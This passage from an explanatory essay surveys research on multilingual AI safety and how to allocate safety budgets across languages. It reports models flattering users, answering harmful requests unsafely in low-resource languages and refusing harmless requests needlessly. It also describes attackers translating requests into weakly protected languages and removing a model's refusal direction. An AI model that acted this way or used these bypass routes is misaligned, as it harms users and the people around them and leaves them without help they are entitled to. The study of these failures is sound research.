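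The score was under 10% in most combinations of language and model. Swahili scored 27% in Llama, but −7% in Mistral and −1% in Qwen 2.5, so transfer varied between models for the same language. These results suggest that English safety training may not reach such languages through the mechanism researchers expected. They don't show how often the models give harmful answers, because a model could decline a request through another internal mechanism or fail to understand it.

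### Agreeing with the user

Some harms come from sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what users think whether or not it is true. For example, a chatbot may agree with a person who says a dangerous plan is a good idea. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages, using 1.1 million test items on subjects from entertainment to illegal activities.

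For each prompt, Shah and colleagues supplied one reply that agreed with the user and another that disagreed or declined, instead of having the model write its own. They then calculated which reply the model assigned a higher probability, after adjusting for length. The table shows how often it was the reply that agreed.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-covered languages |
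|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The last column covers languages that are almost absent from the usual fine-tuning data, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Every model was more sycophantic in these languages than in high-resource ones, by 11.1 to 36.4 percentage points.

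Shah and colleagues chose this design so that they would not mistake clumsy writing in Khmer for unsafe behaviour, but poor comprehension can still affect the result. A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeable reply about half the time. The rates in the last column run from 35% to 57%, so part of the increase may be guesswork. Guesswork is a poor explanation for the rates above 70% that several models reached on the most dangerous subjects in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though a preference for the wording of the agreeable replies might explain some of them.

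Two other studies from October 2026 also found people less protected outside English. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages. When a model's English answer was safe, its answer in the other language was unsafe in 21.9% to 44.4% of cases on average, depending on the model. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models that could fetch a web page while handling a harmful request did so for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in other languages. All ten models fetched pages more often, on average, outside English. Fetching a page does not itself make the answer harmful, and the effect on answers was smaller. When four closed models had to reply in the language of the page, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mostly because of Chinese and Hindi.

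### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found English to be the least safe language overall across 61 configurations, but more than a quarter of those configurations were Grok. A sample with more GPT models might well have ranked Swahili or Javanese as the least safe. The choice of measure also matters. A rate that covers only requests the model handled safely in English leaves out the English failures, so it can't show that a model is less safe in English.

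Translation errors can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. Native speakers checked 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations from MultiJail that Zhang and colleagues used, and found noticeable problems in 11%. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one, so a model might have been marked unsafe for helpfully answering a harmless question. Other mistranslations made dangerous requests harmless, and so easy to answer safely. Such errors produced some of the most extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in request-specific gaps.

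Even an accurately translated request may not be an equivalent test. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 well-translated requests with unusually large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the requests mentioned things that mean little outside the United States, such as Social Security numbers. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 sets of tests and concluded that such tests often miss variation within languages and harms specific to a culture.

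Automated graders are a more serious problem, because their errors can be as large as the gaps researchers are trying to measure. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, the automated grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. Its most common error was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Vij and colleagues used the human verdict wherever the two differed, so these errors did not distort their main results. A study that relied on the grader alone could have missed a gap of 10 or 15 points, or reported one that did not exist. The same network used two automated graders in a later exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026).

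Zhang and colleagues checked their grader against two of the authors, who agreed with it on 93% and 97% of a sample. That is encouraging, but they had native speakers only for Chinese, Thai and Bengali and relied on Google Translate for the other languages. Grading the same GPT-4o mini answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2 raised the measured unsafe response rate from 6.6% to 9.7%.

The scoring rule can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three scoring methods to tests in low-resource languages, with 50 requests to each of three models. One method put the unsafe response rate at 96.0%, another at 62.7% and the third at 2.7%. The rates differed partly because some answers neither refused nor helped. In 31 of 50 cases, an older open model called Vicuna only translated the request into English. A method that treats everything except a refusal as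 unsafe would count those translations as safety failures.

A model can also look safer than it is in a language it understands poorly. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, understands all of them and answers 25 unsafely. In a low-resource language, it understands only 40 of the same requests and answers 20 of those unsafely. Its overall unsafe response rate is lower in the second language (20% against 25%), but its rate among the requests it understood is 50%, twice the English rate. If the developer improves the model's grasp of the language and changes nothing else, the overall rate could rise to 50%.

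Zhang and colleagues considered whether Grok did well outside English because it failed to understand the prompts. A second model checked Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension and found them in only 2.2%. With those answers removed, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Incomprehension therefore doesn't explain why Grok was less safe in English, though it may explain more of the Yoruba results in the Nigerian study. A model that refuses because it didn't understand the request still fails the user, by giving no help rather than an unsafe answer.

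### From less effort to less safety

Most of the comparisons favour English or other high-resource languages. If developers do less safety work in Hausa, it is therefore sensible to guess that Hausa speakers are less safe, but that guess is unreliable for any particular model.

Grok, which was least safe in English, is the clearest counterexample. xAI has not published its safety effort by language, but it would be surprising if the company had done more for Bengali than for English. One possible explanation is that a model with weak safety training is most dangerous in the language it handles best. That might explain Grok's results, but not those of DeepSeek's model, which was also least safe in English despite having one of the lowest unsafe response rates overall. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

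The sycophancy results suggest that effort helps, though the effort that helped may not have been safety work. Shah and colleagues' low-resource group includes Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, which Sarvam-M was built to handle. Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic in that group than in high-resource languages. Gemma 3, which also has broad language coverage, showed almost no difference. Both did much worse in the five least-covered languages. According to Shah and colleagues, the two models stood out because they had training data in the relevant languages and a tokenizer (the program that divides text into pieces for the model) that did not break words in those languages into too many fragments. A developer would normally count both as work on the product rather than on its safety.

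The pattern across subjects fits that explanation. If the main problem were missing safety training, the gap between languages should be widest on dangerous subjects, where English safety training has done the most. In Qwen 2.5 the gap was 19.8 percentage points on dangerous subjects and 18.2 on neutral ones, and the two figures were also close in most of the other models. That looks more like the models being generally weaker in some languages. Shah and colleagues go further, calling their results causal evidence for the tokenizer's role. But languages that tokenizers handle poorly usually have little training text as well, and comparing existing models can't separate the two effects.

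The same difficulty affects nearly every comparison between languages, because the languages that get the least safety effort also tend to have the least pre-training text, the worst translations in test sets and the least reliable automated graders. Controlled experiments are better evidence, and the experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues showed that additional safety effort can protect people. But a developer that wants to know how safe Hausa speakers are has to test the model in Hausa, with people who speak it.

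Even a perfect test would measure only part of the risk. In the running example, each user in S faces eight times the risk of a user in L. That ratio is larger than Faruna's figures imply for any of the four Nigerian languages, and Grok's rates suggest less risk in Bengali than in English. But the risk could be eight times as high with a smaller gap in unsafe response rates. If the model answered harmful requests unsafely twice as often in S as in L, and users in S were four times as likely to make such requests, they would face eight times the risk even if each unsafe answer did the same damage.

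## Who bears the risk that remains?

An unsafe answer in Hausa can hurt the person who asked for it, someone nearby who has never used a chatbot, or a stranger on another continent. A developer that knows only how often its model answers unsafely in Hausa doesn't know which of these people it is putting at risk or how badly they could be hurt.

### Users and the people around them

Users who get harmful or wrong answers in their own language are most directly at risk. Many of them are asking for ordinary help. About a quarter of chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

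The panel gives an example from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". It also turned smallpox into syphilis. These errors come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, by Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), who tested a publicly available translation system on medical text in Amharic and Tigrinya. They also tried rewording the original sentence and translating it through a related language. Neither reduced the danger to patients when the underlying system was poor, so a doctor can't easily make up for poor Tigrinya translation by taking more care.

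Measuring the rate of unsafe responses would not reveal this kind of failure, because a doctor's note about antibiotics is not a harmful request. Training the model to refuse more often wouldn't help either, because the patient needs a system that works well in Tigrinya.

Speakers of low-resource languages can run the same risk in rich countries. Jessica Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, reports that ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Newer models may do better, but Jue worries about a situation where mistakes are hard to catch, when a hospital translates a patient's discharge instructions for medicine and wound care. The doctor can read only the English and the patient may be able to read only the translation, so neither can see that the two don't match.

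A model can also harm people who never use it. The UN panel describes a hypothetical scam in East Africa that is written in local languages and works through mobile money. Safeguards designed for other places might not catch it. The scammer is the model's user and gets the answer he wanted. The victims have to be able to read the message, so most of the harm falls on speakers of the language it is written in.

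Professionals can unintentionally pass on a language model's mistakes to other people. *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026) describes lawyers in Singapore and Qatar who use language models to translate interviews and documents, and journalists in South Africa and India who use them to write routine stories. A mistranslated interview can damage a witness's case. Even if using a chatbot amounts to accepting its risks, the witness hasn't accepted them, because only the lawyer used it.

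### Misuse through the weakest language

An attacker anywhere can translate a request into the language where a model's safeguards are weakest, so weak safeguards in other languages can put English speakers at risk too.

Suppose a model gives a usable answer to 1% of an attacker's requests in English and 20% in one weakly protected language. An attacker who tries each request in both languages, with the two results independent of each other, succeeds with probability

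1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 20.8%

The attacker still succeeds 20.4% of the time if the developer halves the English rate, but only 10.9% of the time if it halves the rate in the other language instead. English speakers who fear such an attack would therefore gain far more from safety work in the other language than from further work in English.

People in L would gain less from the protection of one weak language if the model had several, because an attacker who fails in one can move to the next. In the running example, suppose attackers find S and T equally easy to exploit. A tranche spent on T would leave S as easy to exploit as before, so it would do little for people in L. Their interest is in having the developer protect all the weak languages.

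A language the model handles poorly is also a less reliable tool for attackers than these figures suggest. A system that confuses antibiotics with insecticides will probably garble the instructions for a weapon too. But an attacker might ask in Tigrinya for an answer in English, and any protection that comes from a model's mistakes will shrink as the model improves.

English speakers and speakers of other languages depend on how safe a model is in each other's languages. Grok gave more unsafe answers in English than in Bengali, so a Bengali speaker has reason to care how safe xAI makes Grok in English.

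Nobody knows how much harm this kind of misuse does. The UN panel says that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. An attack might never happen, or a single one might injure more people than all bad answers about medicine combined, so an average number of harms a year describes this risk poorly.

### Why the same mistake does more harm in some places

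A wrong answer is most dangerous when nobody is there to correct it. Popken and Raman, who work on human rights at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. People in the Global South (roughly, Africa, Latin America and most of Asia) tended to use the models for more ambitious work than people in Europe, North America and Oceania, who were more cautious. Models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists where institutions were already stretched.

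In Singapore's small claims tribunals, litigants have no lawyers, and a chatbot gives them legal information, such as how to file documents. If the chatbot is wrong, a claimant may lose a case that a lawyer would have won. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, so poverty is not the only reason people rely on AI. They may also rely on it because of how an institution works.

The interviews are more useful for explaining how such reliance arises than for estimating how common it is, because 56 people in 24 countries averages just over two per country. They also did not cover doctors or nurses as a group, although medicine is where a wrong answer can most obviously injure someone.

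Most of the people Popken and Raman spoke to in the Global South thought language models had been good for their communities. This makes sense if the alternative to an imperfect chatbot is no advice at all. The UN panel mentions studies in Kenya in which English-language AI support for health workers improved patients' outcomes. When people rely heavily on a model, its good answers become more valuable as well as its bad ones more harmful, so withdrawing a product from every weakly protected language might leave people worse off.

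A lack of professionals can greatly increase harm even when the model is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose its mistakes are equally frequent and serious in L and S, but doctors, lawyers and other informed people catch seven eighths of the mistakes in L before they do damage, and none in S. Users in S would then suffer eight times as much harm, which is the gap in the running example. A developer that compared the two languages on a standard test would find no difference.

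Courts and regulators matter for similar reasons. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and the society in which they use it. Orembo, of the policy organisation Research ICT Africa, argues that international safety work concentrates on model risks, while many of the harms Africans already face come from deployment.

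On this view, a model can pass every test its developer sets and still be unsafe in another country. Safety rules often rely on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers and a press that exposes failures. Publishing a frank account of a model's weaknesses protects people only if someone can act on it. The same mistake can also last longer where there is no appeal. If an automated welfare system wrongly cuts off a family's payments, the family may go hungry for a week in a country with a quick appeals process and for a year in a country without one.

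Orembo's article is commentary and offers no measurements, and the distinction is less clear than it looks. Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, citing the antibiotics example. But a developer could find that a model's Tigrinya is poor by testing it before deployment. The failure is due partly to this weakness in the system and partly to any clinic that uses the system without checking it.

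The distinction is more useful for showing what safety spending can't achieve. Several of Orembo's examples, including credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and digital identity schemes that citizens can't refuse, have little to do with how a chatbot answers. Red-teaming in Hausa won't give someone a right of appeal. Orembo's main proposal is therefore a public body, a regional safety institute under the African Union that would pool scarce experts across the continent.

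### Less protection and less help

A needless refusal can also do harm when the user has nobody else to ask. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, investigated whether safety training makes models less helpful in some languages than in others. Comparing a model's answers in Korean and English was not enough to find out, because worse answers in Korean may mean that safety training made the model too cautious in that language, or just that its Korean is poor.

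Yoon and colleagues therefore compared each model with a version of itself without the effects of safety training, using the same requests in the same language. To make such a version, engineers estimate the refusal direction, the difference in the model's internal state between harmful and harmless requests, which Oppong and colleagues also studied. They then alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that the weights can no longer push its internal state in that direction, and the model mostly stops refusing. Because this involves no new training, it is less likely to change the model's Korean.

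The researchers took 100 requests from each of three collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The researchers then gave the requests to both versions of four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders, in case it favoured whichever answer came first.

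They define Safety Cost in a language L as

Cost(L) = P(U ≻ A | L)

Here A is the safety-trained model, U is the version without safety training, and U ≻ A means that the judge prefers U's answer. The extra Safety Cost of using a language L instead of English is Cost(L) − Cost(English). For Gemma 3, the average Safety Cost was 37.6% in Korean and 17.5% in English, so the extra Safety Cost for Korean speakers was 20.1 percentage points.

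A Safety Cost of 50% means the judge liked the two versions equally. Gemma 3's figures are well below that, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model, even in Korean. One likely reason is that removing the safety training also damaged the model slightly, since the modified Gemma 3 scored lower on general tests of ability. The difference between languages is therefore more informative than the Safety Cost in any single language.

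Yoon and colleagues also used the 315 harmful requests in MultiJail to measure how much safety training had lowered each model's unsafe response rate, which they call the Safety Gain. Speakers of a language suffer a "double penalty" if their Safety Gain is smaller than English speakers' and their Safety Cost is higher. The table gives the extra Safety Cost averaged over the five other languages, first for all answers and then for pairs of similar length, since a judge may mistake a long answer for a helpful one.

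| Model | Extra cost, all answers (points) | Extra cost, similar length (points) | Languages with a double penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | 3 of 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | 0 of 5 |

Yoon and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusions that the burden is consistently greater for people who don't use English, and that speakers of most of the languages face a double penalty. The extra burden is clear in two of the four models, close to zero in Llama and negative in Qwen3, and the double penalty appears in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language. The result for Llama is also hard to interpret. Its modified version gave unsafe answers to only 30% of harmful English requests, compared with 66% to 84% for the others, so the procedure may have left much of its safety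 training in place.

Safety Gain also measures protection rather than residual risk, and the two can diverge. Safety training achieved less for Qwen2.5 in Thai than in English, which puts Thai in the double-penalty group. But the finished model was safer in Thai, where it gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 6.7% in English. If the double penalty required a higher final unsafe response rate as well as a higher cost, it would apply to 8 of the 20 combinations. One of those is Gemma 3 in Korean, where the number of unsafe responses differs by a single request out of 315.

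Some of the others are more troubling. Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of harmful requests in Vietnamese and 5.4% in English. It also refused 53 out of 100 of the harmless requests that looked most dangerous in Vietnamese, compared with 22 in English. Vietnamese speakers were therefore more likely both to get harmful answers to harmful requests and to be refused help with these harmless ones.

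Outright refusals explained most of the extra loss of usefulness only for those hardest requests. On the other two collections, the safety-trained models usually answered, but the judge often found their answers less practical or less complete. A developer that counts only refusals would miss this loss, and so would a user with no other answer to compare.

Two further experiments partly support the method. On 300 ordinary requests that didn't sound dangerous, the extra penalty fell from 10.9 points to about zero in Qwen2.5 and from 19.3 to 6.2 in Gemma 3. Most of the penalty therefore seems to come from how the models handle requests that sound dangerous, but about a third of Gemma 3's may have another cause, such as damage from removing the safety training.

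The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of a small Qwen3 model that had only been pre-trained. The training data differed only in that one version got 20,000 English safety examples and the other got 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. English then had the highest Safety Cost, at 57.9%, against an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This agrees with their result for the larger Qwen3 model and suggests that safety training in English alone can make a model most cautious with English speakers. They had too little computing power to repeat the experiment with Gemma 3 or Qwen2.5, the models in which other languages fared worse.

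One limitation is that the requests were translated from English. Korean and Chinese speakers rated a sample of the translations as very faithful, but the Vietnamese requests, for example, were still not questions that a Vietnamese user thought of. The languages also have a fairly large amount of text available. Even Thai, which Yoon and colleagues class as low-resource, has far more than Hausa or Tigrinya. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so nobody outside the companies can apply it to ChatGPT or Claude.

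The AI judge is another source of doubt. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, checked about 100 pairs apiece and agreed with it in about 77% of cases. When both the person and the judge picked a winner, they chose the same answer about 90% of the time. Nobody did this check for Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese. The judge also had instructions to prefer whichever answer held back less, regardless of safety policy. When Llama declined one of the supposedly harmless requests, about how people had made homemade explosives in past conflicts, the judge counted that against it, though many people would think declining was right.

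Despite these problems, the study shows why users bear more than residual risk. Suppose a developer worries that attackers will use Vietnamese to get help with weapons, and trains the model to refuse more often in that language. People everywhere would be a little safer, but Vietnamese speakers would be the ones who couldn't get an answer about a medicine or a pesticide because the question looked suspicious. They would miss those answers most in places with few doctors.

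### The missing injury counts

None of these researchers counted injuries by language. Nigatu and colleagues examined translations and did not follow patients, and Yoon and colleagues examined answers. The United Nations panel mentions deaths linked to chatbots but doesn't break them down by language. The case it describes in most detail involves a 14-year-old boy whose mother testified before the US Congress. The panel also warns that evidence about the effects of AI comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings.

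A useful comparison would need the number of people hurt in connection with each language, the number exposed, and some judgement about who would have been harmed anyway. The exposed population is hard to define because a chatbot can contribute to harm to people who don't use it, such as the neighbours of a scammer who does. Some organisations keep databases of AI incidents, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But harms are more likely to reach these databases, or a developer, in places with lawyers and journalists to expose them.

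Uneven reporting could make the group at higher risk appear to be at lower risk. In the running example, the model causes 900 serious harms a year in L and 800 in S. If people reported half of the harms in L but only one in 50 in S, a database would contain 450 harms from L and 16 from S, or 5 per million users in L and 1.6 in S. The risk per user would appear about three times as high in L as in S, when it is actually eight times as high in S as in L.

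Orembo points out that civil society groups often learn of harms in the communities they work with long before they appear in any official record, so these groups could help fill the gap for users and their neighbours, but they could do little about misuse. If an attacker obtained instructions in Zulu and used them in London, the injuries would appear in British hospital records, and probably only the developer could connect them with Zulu, because it can see the conversation.

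## Which allocation prevents the most harm?

A utilitarian would divide a safety budget by asking where each part of it would spare people the most harm. According to *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, all utilitarian theories share four elements: consequentialism, welfarism, impartiality and aggregationism. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with limited resources, gives a short definition of each. With two further premises about the developer's situation, they make up this argument:

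1. Whether an allocation is right depends only on the value of its consequences (consequentialism).
2. That value depends only on people's well-being (welfarism).
3. It makes no difference whose well-being it is (impartiality).
4. The value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it (aggregationism).
5. A developer can't know in advance whom an unsafe answer will hurt, so it should judge each allocation by its expected results, which means weighting each possible result by its probability.
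6. The available allocations differ only in how many serious harms they prevent, and all serious harms are equally bad.

The developer should therefore choose the allocation that prevents the most expected serious harms.

People who believe in rights usually reject premise 1, and prioritarians reject premise 4 because they give extra weight to the worse off. Utilitarians disagree about premise 5. *Types of Utilitarianism*, from the same textbook, distinguishes expectational utilitarianism from objective utilitarianism, which judges a decision by its actual results. A developer that has to set a budget in advance can only go by expected results.

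Premise 6 is a factual claim and only roughly true, because safety training can also make a model less helpful. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training protected Chinese speakers nearly as much as English speakers, but in most of the models it reduced usefulness more for Chinese speakers. A utilitarian would subtract that loss from the harm prevented. If a tranche in S prevented 400 serious harms but left 50 people without advice that would have saved each of them from one, its net value would be 350 serious harms prevented.

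### Equal marginal returns

Let xᵢ be the amount a developer spends on language i, and Hᵢ(xᵢ) the expected harm that remains in that language. With a budget B, the developer wants to minimize the total ΣHᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σxᵢ = B.

Suppose the last million dollars spent on one language prevents 10 harms, and another million spent on a second language would prevent 30. Moving the million to the second language would prevent 20 more harms overall. The developer can keep reducing harm this way until the next dollar would prevent the same number of harms in every language that receives money, and no more than that in any language that receives none. In symbols, −Hᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every language with a share of the budget, and −Hᵢ′(xᵢ) ≤ λ for the rest. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

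The rule relies on diminishing returns, which are plausible when red-teamers find the most common failures first. A developer that follows it can go wrong when a language has a large starting cost. Suppose two tranches spent on a language would together prevent 1,000 harms, but the first would prevent none on its own because it only pays for finding and training annotators. A developer that compared single tranches would never start work in that language. It should compare the pair with the best alternative use of two tranches, which in the running example prevents 850 harms.

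In that example, the first tranche would prevent 450 harms a year in L, 400 in S and 4 in T, so it goes to L. The second would prevent only 225 in L but still 400 in S, so it goes to S. L and S keep alternating, and T gets nothing until the fifteenth tranche, which would prevent 4 harms in T, 3.5 in L and 3.1 in S. By then, a user's yearly risk is 0.08 in a million in L and still 80 in a million in T, about a thousand times as high.

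### Harms, users and revenue

In *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, Mukherjee and Mathew (2026) argue that most platforms "default to a utilitarian or welfare maximizing approach" when they divide investment between languages. They mean that platforms invest where most of their users are, which makes sense for shareholders. People could make the same charge against AI developers.

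Allocating safety effort by user numbers, revenue or preventable harm produces very different budgets. The table shows how four rules would divide ten tranches in the running example, which starts with 1,708 serious harms a year.

| Rule | Tranches in L | Tranches in S | Tranches in T | Serious harms left a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the most harm | 5 | 5 | 0 | 61 |
| Weight each prevented harm by revenue per user | 7 | 3 | 0 | 115 |
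| Divide in proportion to users | 9 | 1 | 0 | 410 |
| Divide in proportion to revenue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 809 |

Under revenue weighting, the first tranche scores 450 × 20 = 9,000 in L and 400 × 1 = 400 in S. L's score is 22.5 times S's, although the tranche would spare nearly as many people in S. L gets five tranches before S gets any. Still, revenue weighting does much less damage here than dividing the money in proportion to revenue or users. Proportional division doesn't account for diminishing returns, so the developer keeps paying for work in L when there is almost nothing left to fix.

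Only the first rule is utilitarian. Counting users leaves out how much danger they are in and how far the money would reduce it. Weighting by revenue violates impartiality, because it treats an injury to someone who brings in $20 a year as twenty times as important as the same injury to someone who brings in $1. The textbook chapter says that people easily confuse "utilitarian" with outright selfishness, and Mukherjee and Mathew seem to have made a similar mistake.

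The charge doesn't fit how Facebook divided its work on misinformation either. Neither a utilitarian nor someone dividing effort by number of users would have favoured the United States so heavily without evidence that Americans were in far more danger.

Mukherjee and Mathew are right that utilitarian reasoning tends to favour widely spoken languages, since the same improvement helps more people. A company could also use that reasoning to justify a budget it had chosen for commercial reasons. But their own proposal, to allocate money according to how vulnerable a community is and how badly the service treats it, relies on information that a utilitarian would want too.

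On utilitarian grounds, revenue deserves some weight if the company would spend it on safety work. Suppose a tranche in L protected enough revenue to buy another tranche, which the company would spend on S. The tranche in L would then prevent 850 harms instead of 450, counting those prevented by the tranche it funded. This gives no reason to treat harm to a richer user as worse. Higher revenue in L also doesn't show that people there value their safety more, since people in S may pay less only because they have less money.

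### When safety work spreads between languages

So far each tranche has helped speakers of only one language. Suppose a tranche in L also cuts the risk in S by a tenth. The first tranche in L then prevents 450 harms in L and 80 in S, or 530 in total. The second would prevent 225 in L and 72 in S, or 297 in total, whereas a tranche spent directly on S would prevent 360. S should still get the second tranche, but its advantage shrinks from 175 harms to 63. If the spillover were more than about 16%, L would get the second tranche as well.

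The developer can use the same rule as before if it counts the benefits in every language. The return on a tranche in language i becomes

Rᵢ = Σⱼ tᵢⱼHⱼ

where Hⱼ is the number of harms now occurring in language j and tᵢⱼ is the share of them that a tranche in i would remove. Spillover matters most to people in T, who are otherwise last in the queue. If each tranche in L also cut the risk in T by a tenth, five of them would reduce it by 41% without anyone having decided to spend money on T.

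Experiments that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026 are the broadest evidence that safety training spreads to languages it didn't cover. They trained small open models on safety data in 44 languages, then tested them in those languages and 16 others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average unsafe response rate on translated requests fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in the unseen languages, almost exactly the same as in the training languages. In Apertus, a Swiss model, it fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in the unseen languages.

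Those averages are probably too encouraging for many low-resource languages. Ten of the 16 unseen languages are European, and Bosnian barely tests transfer because it is so close to Croatian and Serbian, which are both in the training data. Apertus's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.9% in Bosnian, but only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, the only African languages in the unseen group. Llama improved more than Apertus in both Hausa and Zulu.

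The training method can matter as much as the number of languages included in training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a harmful request in both Bengali and English, with instructions to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student receives only the Bengali request, and training moves its word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's.

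Qin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested it in Swahili. The share of unsafe or unusable answers fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. With direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the share fell only to 53.3%. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that, for models that handle images as well as text, training on English data alone improved safety in unseen languages when it changed only the neurons that several languages share.

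The teacher-student method has two limits. After training, Qwen 3 still failed on 63.8% of its answers in Swahili, with 6.7% unsafe and 57.1% unusable because its Swahili was so poor. The method also needs strong safeguards in English, because the student learns from them. A tranche in S may therefore achieve more after the developer has spent one on L, which a simple comparison of the two languages would miss.

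### What another language costs

Generating the training data can be cheap. Qin and colleagues estimate that producing the example answers with GPT-4o cost $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for methods that need pairs of answers. Their own method needs no such answers. These figures exclude computing costs and native speakers' wages, and they come from experiments on small models with few languages.

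Neuwinger and colleagues used language models to turn 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They then trained on 128 processors, so the computing was not trivial. But once a developer has built such a system, adding another language probably costs much less than starting a separate project for it.

A developer with such a system can protect many languages at once. Suppose it could halve the risk in L, S and T with two tranches. That would prevent 854 harms, compared with 850 if it spent one tranche on L and one on S, and people in T would get the same proportional protection as everyone else. If halving the risk in all three took three tranches, spending them separately would be better, because the best three separate tranches prevent 1,075 harms.

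The multilingual training also had side effects, some of which would affect speakers of every language. After the full training, Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. Olmo 3, another open model, refused 19.8% of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, up from 2.7%. Apertus, however, refused fewer than before. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training data they mixed in may explain some of the lost mathematical ability, so a large developer might be able to avoid that loss. If it couldn't, even a small loss to each of 90 million users in L might outweigh the benefit to people in S.

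A first step that takes much less effort may be possible. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages or recognise them and answer anyway. The three open models they tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba.

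To find out why, Aziz and colleagues calculated the direction in the models' internal states that separates harmful from harmless requests in the high-resource languages, and used it to give every request a harmfulness score. In the low-resource languages, harmful requests still tended to score higher than harmless ones, so the internal states contained much of the information needed to tell them apart. But the harmful requests scored lower than they did in English or German, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

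The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to help set a new threshold. They strengthened the harmfulness signal inside the model when a request scored above the threshold and removed the signal when a request scored below it. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Without any examples from these languages, the procedure helped two of the models but made Llama worse, so a little local data was important.

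This seems to conflict with Oppong and colleagues, who found that little of the English refusal direction reappears in Amharic or Swahili. But even a weakly matching direction can rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues also derived their direction from ten languages, not just English, and altered the models' internal states to observe the effect on refusals, whereas Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational.

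If the result holds for larger models, the first few thousand dollars spent on a neglected language could achieve a great deal, with later improvements costing much more. *TukaBench* paid 50 cents a prompt. At that rate 64 examples cost $32, though recruitment and checking would cost far more. Suppose the whole repair in T cost $2,000 and removed a quarter of the risk. It would prevent 2 harms a year, or 1,000 per million dollars. If a tranche costs $1 million, the first tranche in L prevents 450, so a utilitarian would start with T.

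T is therefore last in the queue only if safety effort has to come in large blocks. The repair would be incomplete, however. After it, Llama still failed to refuse about two thirds of harmful requests in Amharic, and Aziz and colleagues say their method doesn't replace multilingual safety training or guarantee protection against determined attackers.

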